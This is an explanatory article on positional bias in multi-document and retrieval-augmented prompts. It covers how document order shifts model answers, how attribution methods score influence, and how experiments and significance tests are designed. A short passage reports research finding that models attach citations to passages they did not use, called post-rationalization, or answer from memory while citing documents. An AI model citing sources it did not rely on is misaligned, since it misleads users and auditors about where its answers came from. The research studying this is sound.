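# Positional Bias in Multi-Document Prompts and in the Attributions Drawn from Them

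## What positional bias is and why it obscures which document a model used

Positional bias is a language model's tendency to make more or less use of a piece of text depending on where it appears in the prompt. It matters most when a prompt contains several documents, as when a chatbot answers from search results. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with three documents, where the model should give the same answer whether the documents come in the order 1, 2, 3 or 2, 3, 1. Systematic differences between its answers are positional bias. The bias also appears in tools that use scores to identify which document an answer came from. Such a tool may give high scores to whatever is near the start of the prompt, and the cause may be the model, the tool or the order in which a search engine returned the documents.

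Suppose someone asks what year a town's bridge opened, and a program gives a model the question and three documents. The first is a newspaper article that gives the year as 1932, the second is a list of hotels, and the third is an engineer's report that also gives 1932. The model answers "1932", and an explanation tool highlights the year in the newspaper article.

The answer may have come from the newspaper, as most readers would infer from the highlight. But the model may have used the newspaper only because it came first, and would have used the engineer's report if the two had been swapped. The tool may also highlight early text whatever the model does. The search engine may have put the newspaper first because it best matched the question, in which case both its content and its position would favor it. The date may not have come from any document, since models retain many facts from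 training. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle*, found that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered 56.1% of their test questions correctly without any documents.

### How a model processes several documents

The bridge example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component called the retriever selects documents for a question and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. A document's slot is its place in the document order, so the newspaper article is in slot 1 and the engineer's report is in slot 3.

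The model receives the documents as one long string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers, networks that produce text one token at a time from all the tokens so far. Their central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes weights over other tokens that determine how much information to take from each. *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (MIT News, 2025) describes two further parts that make order matter. A causal mask allows each token to attend only to tokens that came before it, and positional encodings give the network information about each token's position.

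In the bridge prompt, the mask makes the model process the newspaper article without access to the engineer's report, but lets it use the article when it processes the report. Swapping the documents reverses this, so the model's internal computation changes even though the documents' wording stays the same. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, by Xinyi Wu and colleagues, concludes that the mask biases the model toward earlier words, while the positional encodings bias it toward nearby ones.

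To measure the effect of a document's position, researchers build simplified test prompts in which exactly one document, the gold document, contains the answer. The others are distractors. A hard distractor looks relevant to the question, and an easy one does not. Liu and colleagues used Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. Their distractors were hard because they chose the passages that a retriever ranked as most relevant among those without the answer.

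A position profile plots accuracy, the gold document's measured influence, or the score a tool assigns to that document against its position in the prompt. Primacy is greater use of material near the start of the prompt, and recency is greater use of material near the end. A profile with both has the U shape that gave *Lost in the Middle* its title. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) measure primacy and recency by how much accuracy rises when the gold document is at the start or the end, respectively, instead of in the middle. For a 2.8-billion-parameter transformer given ten documents, they found 5.2 percentage points of primacy and 7.5 of recency.

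### Ways of scoring which document mattered

Accuracy profiles describe a model's behaviour over many questions. A reader with a single answer wants to know how much it relied on each document, meaning how much the output would change if that document's content were absent or different. An attribution method is any procedure that scores each document or token for its influence on an output. Five families of attribution methods are in common use.

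- Attention-based methods take the attention weights that the model computed while producing the answer and treat them as importance scores.
- Gradient-based methods calculate how strongly the answer's score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each input token.
- Ablation removes or masks part of the input and measures how the output changes, usually as a drop in the probability of the original answer.
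- A Shapley value is a document's average added contribution over all subsets of the other documents.
- Citations are source markers that the model writes into its own answer, typically a passage number at the end of a sentence.

The bridge example shows why Shapley values are useful. Removing either the newspaper article or the engineer's report alone might change nothing, because the other still gives the year. Simple ablation would then give both documents a score near zero. The Shapley value also counts what the newspaper adds when the report is missing, so the two documents share the credit. Computing the values exactly takes a lot of computation because ten documents have 1,024 subsets, so Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, estimate them from a sample of the subsets.

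Unlike the other four, citations are part of the model's output and do not measure influence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also used that passage to produce the statement. A model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that agrees with the answer, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

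Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. They then appended four words of the model's answer to an irrelevant passage about a Batman television episode and ran the prompt again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the television passage, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt. Across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citations for between 9% and 15% of the model's claims moved to the passage with the planted words, compared with 3% on a set built from web pages. These rates are well below the 57%, but the model was much smaller and the scoring rules were different, so the two results do not conflict.

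A citation may also hide that the model used no document. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact must have taken it from memory. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could check, depending on the model, and more often when the false date was further from the true one. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. So a reader who finds "[1]" after "1932" in the bridge answer knows where to check the date but learns little about where the model got it.

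### Three reasons why scores favour a slot

If an attribution method gives slot 1 the highest average score across thousands of prompts, at least three different things could be the cause.

A model position effect is a real change in how much a model relies on a document when the document is moved. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Vicuna-7B, a small open model, 20 documents per question. It answered 62.8% of questions correctly with the gold document in slot 1 and 51.3% with the same document in slot 15. Only the position changed, so the 11.5-point drop reflects the model's behavior, and an attribution method that scored the document lower in slot 15 could well be right.

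The effect is smaller in many recent models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also used 20 documents, reports the gap between a model's best and worst slots. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and models that write out long reasoning before answering were barely affected. These figures are averages over hundreds of questions, so they can hide changes in individual answers. If moving the gold document turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, average accuracy hardly changes. A small gap makes a strong position effect in any one prompt less likely but doesn't rule it out.

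A method artefact is a preference for certain positions that comes from the attribution method and not from the model. Raw attention weights are the standard example. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of tokens that attract very large attention weights but carry almost no meaning. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token of the input often receives the highest weight in 98% of attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own set of weights. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. If the bridge prompt opened directly with the newspaper article, the article's first word might be "The", and that word could receive more attention than the date. An attention-based score for the whole article would then be high for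 a reason unrelated to its content. Many prompts open with a special start token or instructions, so most of the excess weight falls outside the documents, and the size of the artefact depends on which tokens the method counts.

The third possibility is a rank confound. Retrievers usually put their best match first, so slot 1 tends to hold the most relevant document, and its high average score may reflect relevance alone. Randl and colleagues tested three models with ten short documents per prompt. When the documents were in search order, the Shapley-based scores were highest for the first few documents in all three models. When the researchers shuffled the documents, the average scores evened out across slots. This suggests that content caused the higher early scores, but the researchers had told the models in the prompt that the documents were in ranked order, which they expected to influence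 the scores.

It would be just as wrong to infer from the search ranking which documents the model relied on. In the same experiments, the retriever's top-ranked document was not among the three that most influenced the answer in 16% to 77.5% of queries, depending on the retriever, the model and the question set.

Training can also turn rank order into a position effect in the model. Ma and colleagues point out that training prompts built from ranked search results have the hardest distractors in the early slots. In such data, a document that looks like the answer is less likely to be the answer if it appears early, so a model that learns the data well will give less weight to early slots. When they changed the order of distractors in the training data, the trained model's position profile shifted in the direction they predicted.

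The three causes can act together, and a profile of scores does not show how much each contributes. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) put two documents in each prompt and compared four attribution methods. Some methods favored the earlier document and others the later one. These positional preferences remained when the documents were reversed, which argues against content as the explanation. The researchers concluded that the preferences may come from the model, the attribution methods, or both. However, if two methods are meant to measure the same reliance in the same prompts and they favor opposite positions, at least one of them is wrong about the model.

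### Why even scores are not proof of a good method

If a model has a position effect, a faithful attribution method should give the same document different scores in different slots. Suppose the engineer's report in the bridge prompt is replaced with a bus timetable, so that only the newspaper article gives the year. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that removing the article lowers the probability of "1932" by 0.6 when the article is in slot 1, by 0.1 when it is in slot 2 and by 0.2 when it is in slot 3. A faithful method must reproduce these differences. A method that returned 0.3 in every slot would look unbiased but would misstate the article's effect in all three.

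A method can also produce a flat position profile by accident. Random scores are flat on average. A method with a recency artefact also produces flat scores if the model it explains has an equally strong primacy bias, because the two biases cancel. A method's position profile should therefore be compared with the model's own profile, measured separately, rather than with a horizontal line.

### Two questions that need different controls

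Much confusion about positional bias comes from treating two questions as one. The first is what the model relied on in this exact prompt, which an auditor needs to know to trace a wrong answer back to its source. To find out, the auditor keeps the documents in their original order and changes only their content, for example by deleting the newspaper article's date or changing it to 1947, then checks whether the answer changes accordingly. With the invented numbers above and the article in slot 1, the model's reliance on the article is 0.6. Part of that figure is due to the slot, but it should still be included because the model did rely on the article that much in this prompt.

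The second question is how much a document contributes regardless of its slot. This matters to someone deciding which documents to keep in a collection, or how to divide a payment among their publishers. To remove the slot's effect, the investigator has to vary the order, repeat the measurement and average the results, which gives 0.3 for the newspaper article. A payment based on 0.6 would reward the publisher for the retriever's choice of slot. The auditor still needs the 0.6, because 0.3 would understate by half how much the article mattered on the day.

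Shapley values are easy to match to the wrong question because they are also averages. They average over which other documents are present, not over the documents' positions. If the documents keep their original order throughout the calculation, the result still includes the model's position effect and belongs with the first question.

The two questions have the same answer only when a model's output does not depend on document order. Wang and colleagues aimed to give models this property by changing how attention works between documents. For other models, an investigator first has to choose which question to answer, and still needs to check the attribution method under either control. Keeping the order fixed leaves any method artefact in the scores. Averaging over orders can spread an artefact evenly across the documents, so that it no longer favours one of them, but the investigator cannot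 tell from the average alone whether the unevenness that disappeared came from the method or from the model.

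## Measuring position effects by moving the document that holds the answer

An investigator can measure a model's own position effect without an attribution method. In the standard test, the investigator moves the gold document (the one that holds the answer) through the prompt, leaves the question and the other documents unchanged, and records how often the model answers correctly at each position. The resulting position profile can later serve as a reference for examining an attribution tool's scores.

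### The procedure

Liu and colleagues set the pattern that most later experiments follow.

1. Choose questions with short answers and a known source. They took 2,655 real Google queries for which human annotators had marked a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer.
2. Add distractors. They used hard ones from a retriever, 19 for a 20-document prompt.
3. Build one prompt for each slot under test, with the same 20 documents in each. Every slot needs a full run over all the questions, so researchers usually test about five slots and not all 20.
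4. Keep everything else fixed, including the instructions, the relative order of the distractors and the decoding settings. They had the model choose its most probable token at each step, so that random sampling would not add variation.
5. Score the answers. They counted an output as correct if any accepted answer appeared in it.
6. Run two baselines, one with no documents and one with the gold document alone.

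The no-document score is roughly what a model would get without using the documents, and the gold-only score is roughly what it would get if the distractors didn't lower its accuracy. A slot's accuracy is hard to interpret without these two scores. For example, 57% is a good result for a model that scores 30% with no documents, but a poor one if it already scores 56%.

Step 4 can never hold completely, because moving one document displaces others. When the gold document moves from slot 1 to slot 10, nine distractors each move up one slot, and the most relevant distractor comes first in the prompt. Swapping the gold document with the distractor in slot 10 would move only one distractor, but by nine slots. To check whether the ranking of the distractors mattered, Liu and colleagues shuffled them and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the gold document was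 first and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the accuracy curve stayed U-shaped.

It is also important to test the same document at each position. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed sentences from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and asked 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to pick each missing sentence from several options. Errors were most common when the gap was early in the report and became rarer toward the end. Recency may explain this, but each position tested different sentences, and the early ones may have been harder to guess.

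### The original results from 2023

Liu and colleagues first released their results in 2023 and tested models from that time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 documents and the two baselines.

| Model | No documents | Slot 1 | Slot 5 | Slot 10 | Slot 15 | Slot 20 | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
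| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the gold document moved from slot 1 to slot 10 in a 20-document prompt. With the gold document in slot 10 or 15, it did worse than with no documents, although the answer was in the prompt. With 30 documents, the longer-context version of the model fell below its no-document score in five of the seven slots tested. The 19 or 29 distractors must therefore have made the models miss some questions that they could have answered from memory.

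The distractors also lowered accuracy when the gold document was in the best position. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the gold document and 75.8% when that document came first among 20, a loss of 12.5 points.

A slot's number affects accuracy less than the number of documents after it does. The longer-context GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 63.1% with the gold document in slot 20 of 20 and 51.8% with it in slot 20 of 30. Accuracy with the gold document in slot 1 changed much less, from 76.9% with ten documents to 73.4% with 30. Measured position effects therefore apply only to prompts of about the same length, so an investigator can't use a 20-document experiment to estimate the effect of slot 10 in a 12-document prompt.

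The U shape fits GPT-3.5-Turbo best. LongChat-13B showed strong primacy bias and hardly any recency bias, and MPT-30B-Instruct did best with the gold document last. Among the Llama-2 models, tested with 20 documents, the 7-billion-parameter version showed almost only recency bias, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed both. On a subset of 500 questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models, but its accuracy still followed a U shape. In a small independent replication with ten documents and a compressed Llama-2 7B, accuracy was again lowest with the gold document near the middle, in position 5, though the curve was lopsided.

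Liu and colleagues ran a second test, with almost no language in it, to find out whether the difficulty lay in understanding the passages. They gave each model a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked it to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list, and the longer-context GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy in its worst case with 300 pairs. Some models therefore had trouble finding an exact match even when the task required no reading comprehension.

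In both tests the question came after the material, so the models had to process each document without access to the question. Liu and colleagues then put the question both before and after the material. This nearly solved the problem on the identifier lists, where the longer-context GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 100% with 300 pairs. It made little difference on the document questions, where accuracy rose slightly with the gold document in slot 1 and fell slightly elsewhere. Repeating the question is easy, but it does not generally fix position effects in document prompts.

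### Newer models, four languages and longer reasoning

Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document design in October 2026 with eight models. These included GPT-5.2 and models ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They put the gold document in slots 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 and used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst slots, in percentage points, with long reasoning switched off.

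| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The researchers conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model clearly has more bias than the rest, but the trend is weak above 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the four languages, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-8B both have a gap of 4.1 points, though DeepSeek-V4 is about 200 times the size of Qwen3-8B. Arabic goes against the trend, with a gap of 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B and gaps above 6 for the two DeepSeek models. Arabic is not harder for every model, since GPT-5.2 had its smallest gap there.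 Some of the variation between languages may come from the questions, because the researchers drew a sample for each language.

Better models may not explain the whole difference between GPT-5.2's 2.1 points and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22, because the tests were not equally hard. Liu and colleagues used hard distractors, while Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset. Most of those random distractors would have been about something else, so a model could often find the gold document by matching a name in the question. The questions also came from different collections. When Liu and colleagues tried random distractors, their 2023 models became more accurate but still lost accuracy when the gold document was in the middle. Easy distractors therefore don't account for the whole improvement, but the two papers don't show how much of it comes from the models.

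A comparison that holds the questions constant shows a less dramatic effect. *BERAG* (2026) tested two generations of a model that reads images and text, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, on the same 256 visual questions with 20 documents each. Qwen2-VL did badly when the document holding the answer was anywhere between slots 5 and 12. Qwen3-VL was more accurate overall but still did much better when that document was among the first four.

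The profiles became flatter when Li and colleagues turned on long reasoning, or "thinking" mode, in DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. To see why, they scored each question from 0 to 5 by the number of slots in which the model answered it correctly, then examined the 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher with thinking. In 38.4% of these, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had cited some documents but missed the most relevant one. The remaining 33.9% had no visible explanation.

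This analysis explains the gain in accuracy better than it explains the flatter profile. A question that the model got wrong in all five slots without thinking, and right in all five with it, would be among the 65 even though the document's position made no difference. Sampling questions that the model got right in some slots but not others would have tested the claim about position more directly.

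The same researchers ran a multiple-choice test in which they moved the correct option from A to D. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points between option positions when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but a gap of 2.7 points between document slots. The results show that one kind of position effect predicts little about another, so measuring the effect of document position requires a test that moves documents.

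### How large a gap chance can produce

The best-minus-worst gap cannot be negative, so random variation always pushes it above zero. It also grows with the number of slots tested, since more slots give more chances for an unusually high or low score. A gap of two points over five slots may therefore be mostly random variation.

The following estimate is not from the paper. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in every slot. With 500 questions, the standard error of each slot's accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of five independent, normally distributed scores exceeds the lowest by 2.33 standard errors on average. Five equally good slots, each tested on its own 500 questions, would therefore have an average gap of about 4.2 points between the highest and lowest scores. Every English gap in the table above is smaller than this, except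 Qwen3-1.7B's.

Li and colleagues used the same 500 questions in every slot, though, which lowers the figure. A hard question tends to be hard in every slot, so the five scores rise and fall together. The gap expected by chance therefore depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong when the gold document moves. If 8% of answers switch between any two slots, half of them in each direction, five equally good slots would show an average gap of about 2.1 points, the same as GPT-5.2's. If only 2% switch, the expected gap is about 1.0. GPT-5.2's English gap could be entirely noise or about half real, and we can't tell which from the average scores alone.

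The agreement between models is also evidence that some of the effect is real. Most of the models in the study did better with the gold document near the start or the end than in the middle, whereas chance would scatter the best positions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since all the models answered the same questions. The 2023 results are much less likely to be due to chance. With 2,655 questions, chance would produce a gap of only about 2.2 points even between independent samples, and the smallest 20-document gap, Claude-1.3's, was 4.2 points.

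A proper test pairs the results by question. For two slots chosen in advance, McNemar's test compares the number of questions answered correctly only in the first slot with the number answered correctly only in the second, and checks whether they differ by more than chance allows. The investigator can estimate a range for the difference between the slots with a bootstrap, which means drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's results for all slots together, recomputing the difference, and repeating this a few thousand times.

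Neither method works unchanged on the best-minus-worst gap, because the investigator picks the two slots after seeing the results. A bootstrap interval for that gap will almost always lie above zero, whether or not slots matter. A shuffling test is better. The investigator randomly reassigns each question's five results to the five slots, recomputes the best-minus-worst gap, and repeats this many times. If slots make no difference, the real gap should be similar in size to the shuffled ones.

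*Lost at the End* (2026) set its rules before running the test and reported intervals for differences between particular slots. It gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another image-and-text model, ten passages for each of 240 questions, with one or two passages containing the answer in chosen slots. The model scored 9.2 points higher with one such passage in slot 1 than with two in slots 5 and 10 (interval 4.2 to 14.6). When slot 1 already held one, adding a second in slot 10 raised the score by 2.9 points (interval −0.4 to 6.3), so the second passage may not have helped. With only 240 questions, the intervals are too wide to establish much about small effects.

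A model served over the internet may also give different answers to an identical prompt, and the experimenter should measure this separately. *Where You Put It Matters* (2026) measured it for models that take several audio clips as input. On a task about the duration of sounds, Gemini 3.8 Flash's result switched between right and wrong 16.2% of the time when the clips stayed in the same order and 17.8% when the order changed, so nearly all the switching would have happened without reordering. For Qwen3.5 Omni Plus on the same task, the rates were 8.5% and 19.3%, so order made a large difference. Without the repeated runs in the same order, the two models would have looked about equally sensitive to order.

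### Long prompts and models released since GPT-5.2

The audio experiment also suggests that recent models still show position effects. Over ten tasks, the gap between the best and worst of five positions ranged from 5.8 to 13.8 points across the five models, and all the effects were statistically significant. The best position varied by model. Qwen3.5 did best with the relevant clip first and Gemini 3.8 did worst with it there, so Qwen3.5's lead grew from about 4 points on average to 11.2 in the first position. The sizes of these effects may not carry over from audio clips to text documents.

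The most detailed results on recent models with long text prompts come from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They moved the task itself instead of a gold document. Each prompt contained one school mathematics problem for the model to solve, placed at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler text. The filler was other problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose.

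In 64,000-token prompts where the surrounding problems had worked solutions, three models from 2026 did about as well with the target problem in the middle as at the end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4 points in the middle, and GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 each gained 2. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32, compared with 88 for the older MiMo-v2-Flash. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle at every length. Three of the four were using their thinking modes, so long reasoning does not make every model immune to position effects.

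This counterexample may be a special case, because a prompt full of unsolved problems leaves some doubt about which one the model should solve, and a problem at the very end is the natural choice. In the five older models tested, 76% of wrong answers with the task in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the task was at the end. With unrelated prose at 8,000 tokens, the same models showed almost no position effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that confusion between similar questions could explain much of what they measured. They used only 50 problems per condition, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points at 50% accuracy, so only the large differences are informative.

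The surrounding text seems to matter at least as much as the prompt's length. A position that is harmless when the other documents are unrelated can lower accuracy when they are similar, which is another reason to distrust flat profiles from experiments with random distractors. Retrievers are designed to fill the prompt with similar documents, and experiments with real search rankings measure that case directly.

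### Why accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance

Accuracy is only an indirect measure of how much a model relies on the gold document, partly because models remember some answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer over half of the 2023 questions from memory, so a correct answer to one of those questions doesn't show whether the model used the document.

Remembered answers also make gaps hard to compare between models. In the 2023 table, Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct have nearly equal gaps, of 4.2 and 4.5 points, but position mattered more for Claude-1.3 relative to what the documents contributed. Claude-1.3's gain over its no-document baseline rose from 7.6 points with the gold document in its worst slot to 11.8 points in its best, an increase of about half. For MPT-30B-Instruct, the gain rose from 20.3 to 24.8 points, an increase of about a fifth.

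An investigator can reduce the problem by keeping only the questions that the model gets wrong without documents, because a correct answer then probably came from the prompt. But these questions tend to be about obscure facts, and their profile may not hold for questions about common facts.

Ceiling effects cause a different error by hiding differences in how much a model relies on the document. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, hid single facts in very long prompts and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved them with high accuracy from every position, even near its maximum input length. This doesn't show that the model relied on the text equally at every position. In an invented example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 with the gold document in slot 1, 0.70 with it in slot 10, and 0.05 without it. The model answers correctly from both slots, so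 its accuracy profile is flat, but its reliance on the document, measured as the increase in that probability, is 0.94 in slot 1 and 0.65 in slot 10. Using harder questions, or measuring the answer's probability instead of scoring it right or wrong, would expose the difference.

A more direct approach is to edit the document. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first identified, for each of 15 systems, the questions it could answer without documents. They then edited one statement in a passage to support a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model gave that answer. Since the model had previously answered correctly, switching to the planted answer is strong evidence that it used the passage. They moved the statement to the beginning, middle or end of the passage but kept the passage in the same slot, so the experiment tests the effect of position within a document.

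When instructed to treat the documents as the main source of truth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was most accurate on unedited passages if the answer was at the beginning (93.0%, against 89.9% at the end). With passages edited to state a wrong answer, it adopted that answer more often when the statement was at the end (28.2% of cases) than at the beginning (18.9%). Accuracy alone is therefore a misleading measure of how much this model relies on different parts of a passage.

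Averaged over all 15 systems, adoption was also highest at the end, but the individual rates have no error margins. In a separate check of two models with 300 questions each, adoption was 10.9 and 9.6 points higher at the end than in the middle under the same instructions, and both bootstrap intervals excluded zero. When the instructions allowed the models to prefer their own knowledge, the differences were smaller and the intervals included zero. The measured position effect therefore depends partly on what the prompt tells the model to trust, so investigators should test with the instructions the real system uses.

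Zhou and colleagues also moved whole passages in a smaller experiment with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on 500 questions. They put the edited passage in slot 1, 2 or 4, and both models gave the planted answer most often when the passage was in slot 4, the last slot.

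## Measuring order effects with real search results

The moved-gold-document test places a single gold document among chosen distractors, but in a working system the retriever may return several documents that hold the answer, or none. Many of the other documents are hard distractors, and the retriever puts the best matches first. For the bridge question, the top two results could easily be the engineer's report and an article about a different bridge in the same town. A model that favours slot 1 would then favour whichever of these the retriever ranked first.

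### Comparing clever orderings with random ones

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested how much order matters under these conditions. They searched 27 million Wikipedia passages for answers to 1,500 questions, 500 from each of three public collections. They used two retrievers, BM25, which matches keywords, and BGE, which compares numerical representations of meaning. The researchers ran each with and without a re-ranker, a second model that re-sorts the top 25 results. Qwen 2.5 7B and three Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters then answered the questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which passages held the answer and which responses were correct.

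To measure how misleading a passage was, the researchers showed a model that passage alone and told it to abstain if the answer wasn't there. The passage's distracting effect is 1 − P(abstain), the probability that the model answers anyway. They called a passage a hard distractor if its effect was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. The top ten passages included at least one hard distractor for 50.5% of questions with keyword search alone, and for 65.5% with BGE and the re-ranker. The better retrievers found more passages with the answer, but also more that misled the model.

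The researchers first measured Qwen's position effect in controlled prompts. With one gold passage and four weak distractors, accuracy ranged from 79.0% with the gold passage in slot 2 to 82.7% with it in slot 5. They then removed the gold passage and placed a hard distractor at different positions among weak ones. The model should have abstained, but it answered in 36–44% of cases when the hard distractor was near the start or end, and in 28–34% when it was in the middle. Qwen therefore favoured passages in the outer slots, whether they were right or wrong.

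The main experiment used five orderings of the top five real search results. Two were based on the controlled measurements. One put the top-ranked passages in the positions where a gold passage had helped Qwen or Llama most, and the other put them where a hard distractor had done the least harm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with BGE and the re-ranker.

| Model | Search order | Reversed | Random | Best slots for gold | Safest slots for distractors |
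|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

Neither clever ordering beat the random one by more than 0.9 points, and no ordering differed significantly from random. The results were similar for the other retrievers. With ten passages, the one exception was a gain of 2.1 points for Qwen with BGE and no re-ranker. That is no more than chance would produce over dozens of comparisons.

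However, the researchers compared each ordering only with the random one. Reversing the search order, which puts the best match next to the question, gave higher accuracy than the search order itself in 12 of the 14 combinations of model, retriever and number of passages that used BM25 or BGE. Most of the gains were below one point and the combinations shared questions, so this is weak evidence that the average effect of order is small rather than zero.

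### Why the effect can cancel in the average but decide single answers

Cuconasu and colleagues explain the small differences by competition for the favoured slots. Moving the top-ranked passage to a better slot helps when that passage holds the answer and hurts when it is a hard distractor. Their controlled results show that the two effects can be of similar size. Moving Qwen's gold passage from slot 3 to slot 5 raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Moving a hard distractor between the same slots lowered it by 2.3 points when the gold passage was in slot 1 or 2. (With the gold passage in slot 4, accuracy rose by 0.8 points, so the cost depends on the rest of the prompt.)

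One of their examples asked when the United States last hosted the Olympics; the correct answer was 2002. The gold passage, in slot 2, listed the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City. A hard distractor in slot 5 covered only the Summer Games, and Qwen answered 1996. When the researchers moved the distractor to slot 3 and left the gold passage in place, Qwen answered 2002. If another question had its gold passage in slot 5, the same move would turn a right answer into a wrong one. Average accuracy across the two questions would then stay the same, even though order had decided both answers.

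Competition is probably not the whole explanation. When several passages hold the answer, the model is likely to find one whatever their order. Llama 3.3 70B also answered 92.2% of the questions from one collection without any passages, which leaves little for order to affect. Qwen's position effect was only 3.7 points in the controlled five-passage prompts, and the effects in the Llama models were weaker, so a clever ordering could never have gained much. A more direct test would delete the hard distractors from real search results and check whether clever orderings then beat random ones.

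The significance tests also suggest that many answers switched between right and wrong, in both directions. The following estimate is not from the paper. Qwen answered 37 more questions correctly in random order than in search order, but the difference was not significant. In a paired test such as McNemar's, a net gain of 37 is not significant at the 5% level only if at least 357 of the 1,500 answers, or about 24%, switched. If the researchers tested each collection separately and the gain was equal in all three, switches in 8% of the answers would be enough.

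### How the kind and number of documents change the profile

In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) moved a gold document through every position in prompts of five or ten documents. They filled the other positions with random documents, hard distractors from a keyword search, or unfiltered search results, some of which could also hold the answer. They tested four models, from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to Mixtral-8x7B.

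The three larger models showed no significant position effect among random documents, but all four models showed one among hard distractors and among unfiltered search results. With five documents and questions from Google users, Llama-2-7B's score fell by 12.5% when the gold document moved from first to last among hard distractors, but by only 1.2% among random documents. The same move raised Mixtral's score by 6.8% among hard distractors and changed it by about 2% among random documents. Li and colleagues used random distractors, so these results add to the doubts about the small gaps they found in newer models.

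How performance varied with position also depended on the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two documents, Llama-2-7B did better with the gold document in slots 2 to 4 than in slot 1 or 5, the reverse of the usual U shape. Position effects were generally smaller on HotpotQA. They were also smaller with ten documents than with five, so adding documents doesn't always make a model more sensitive to position.

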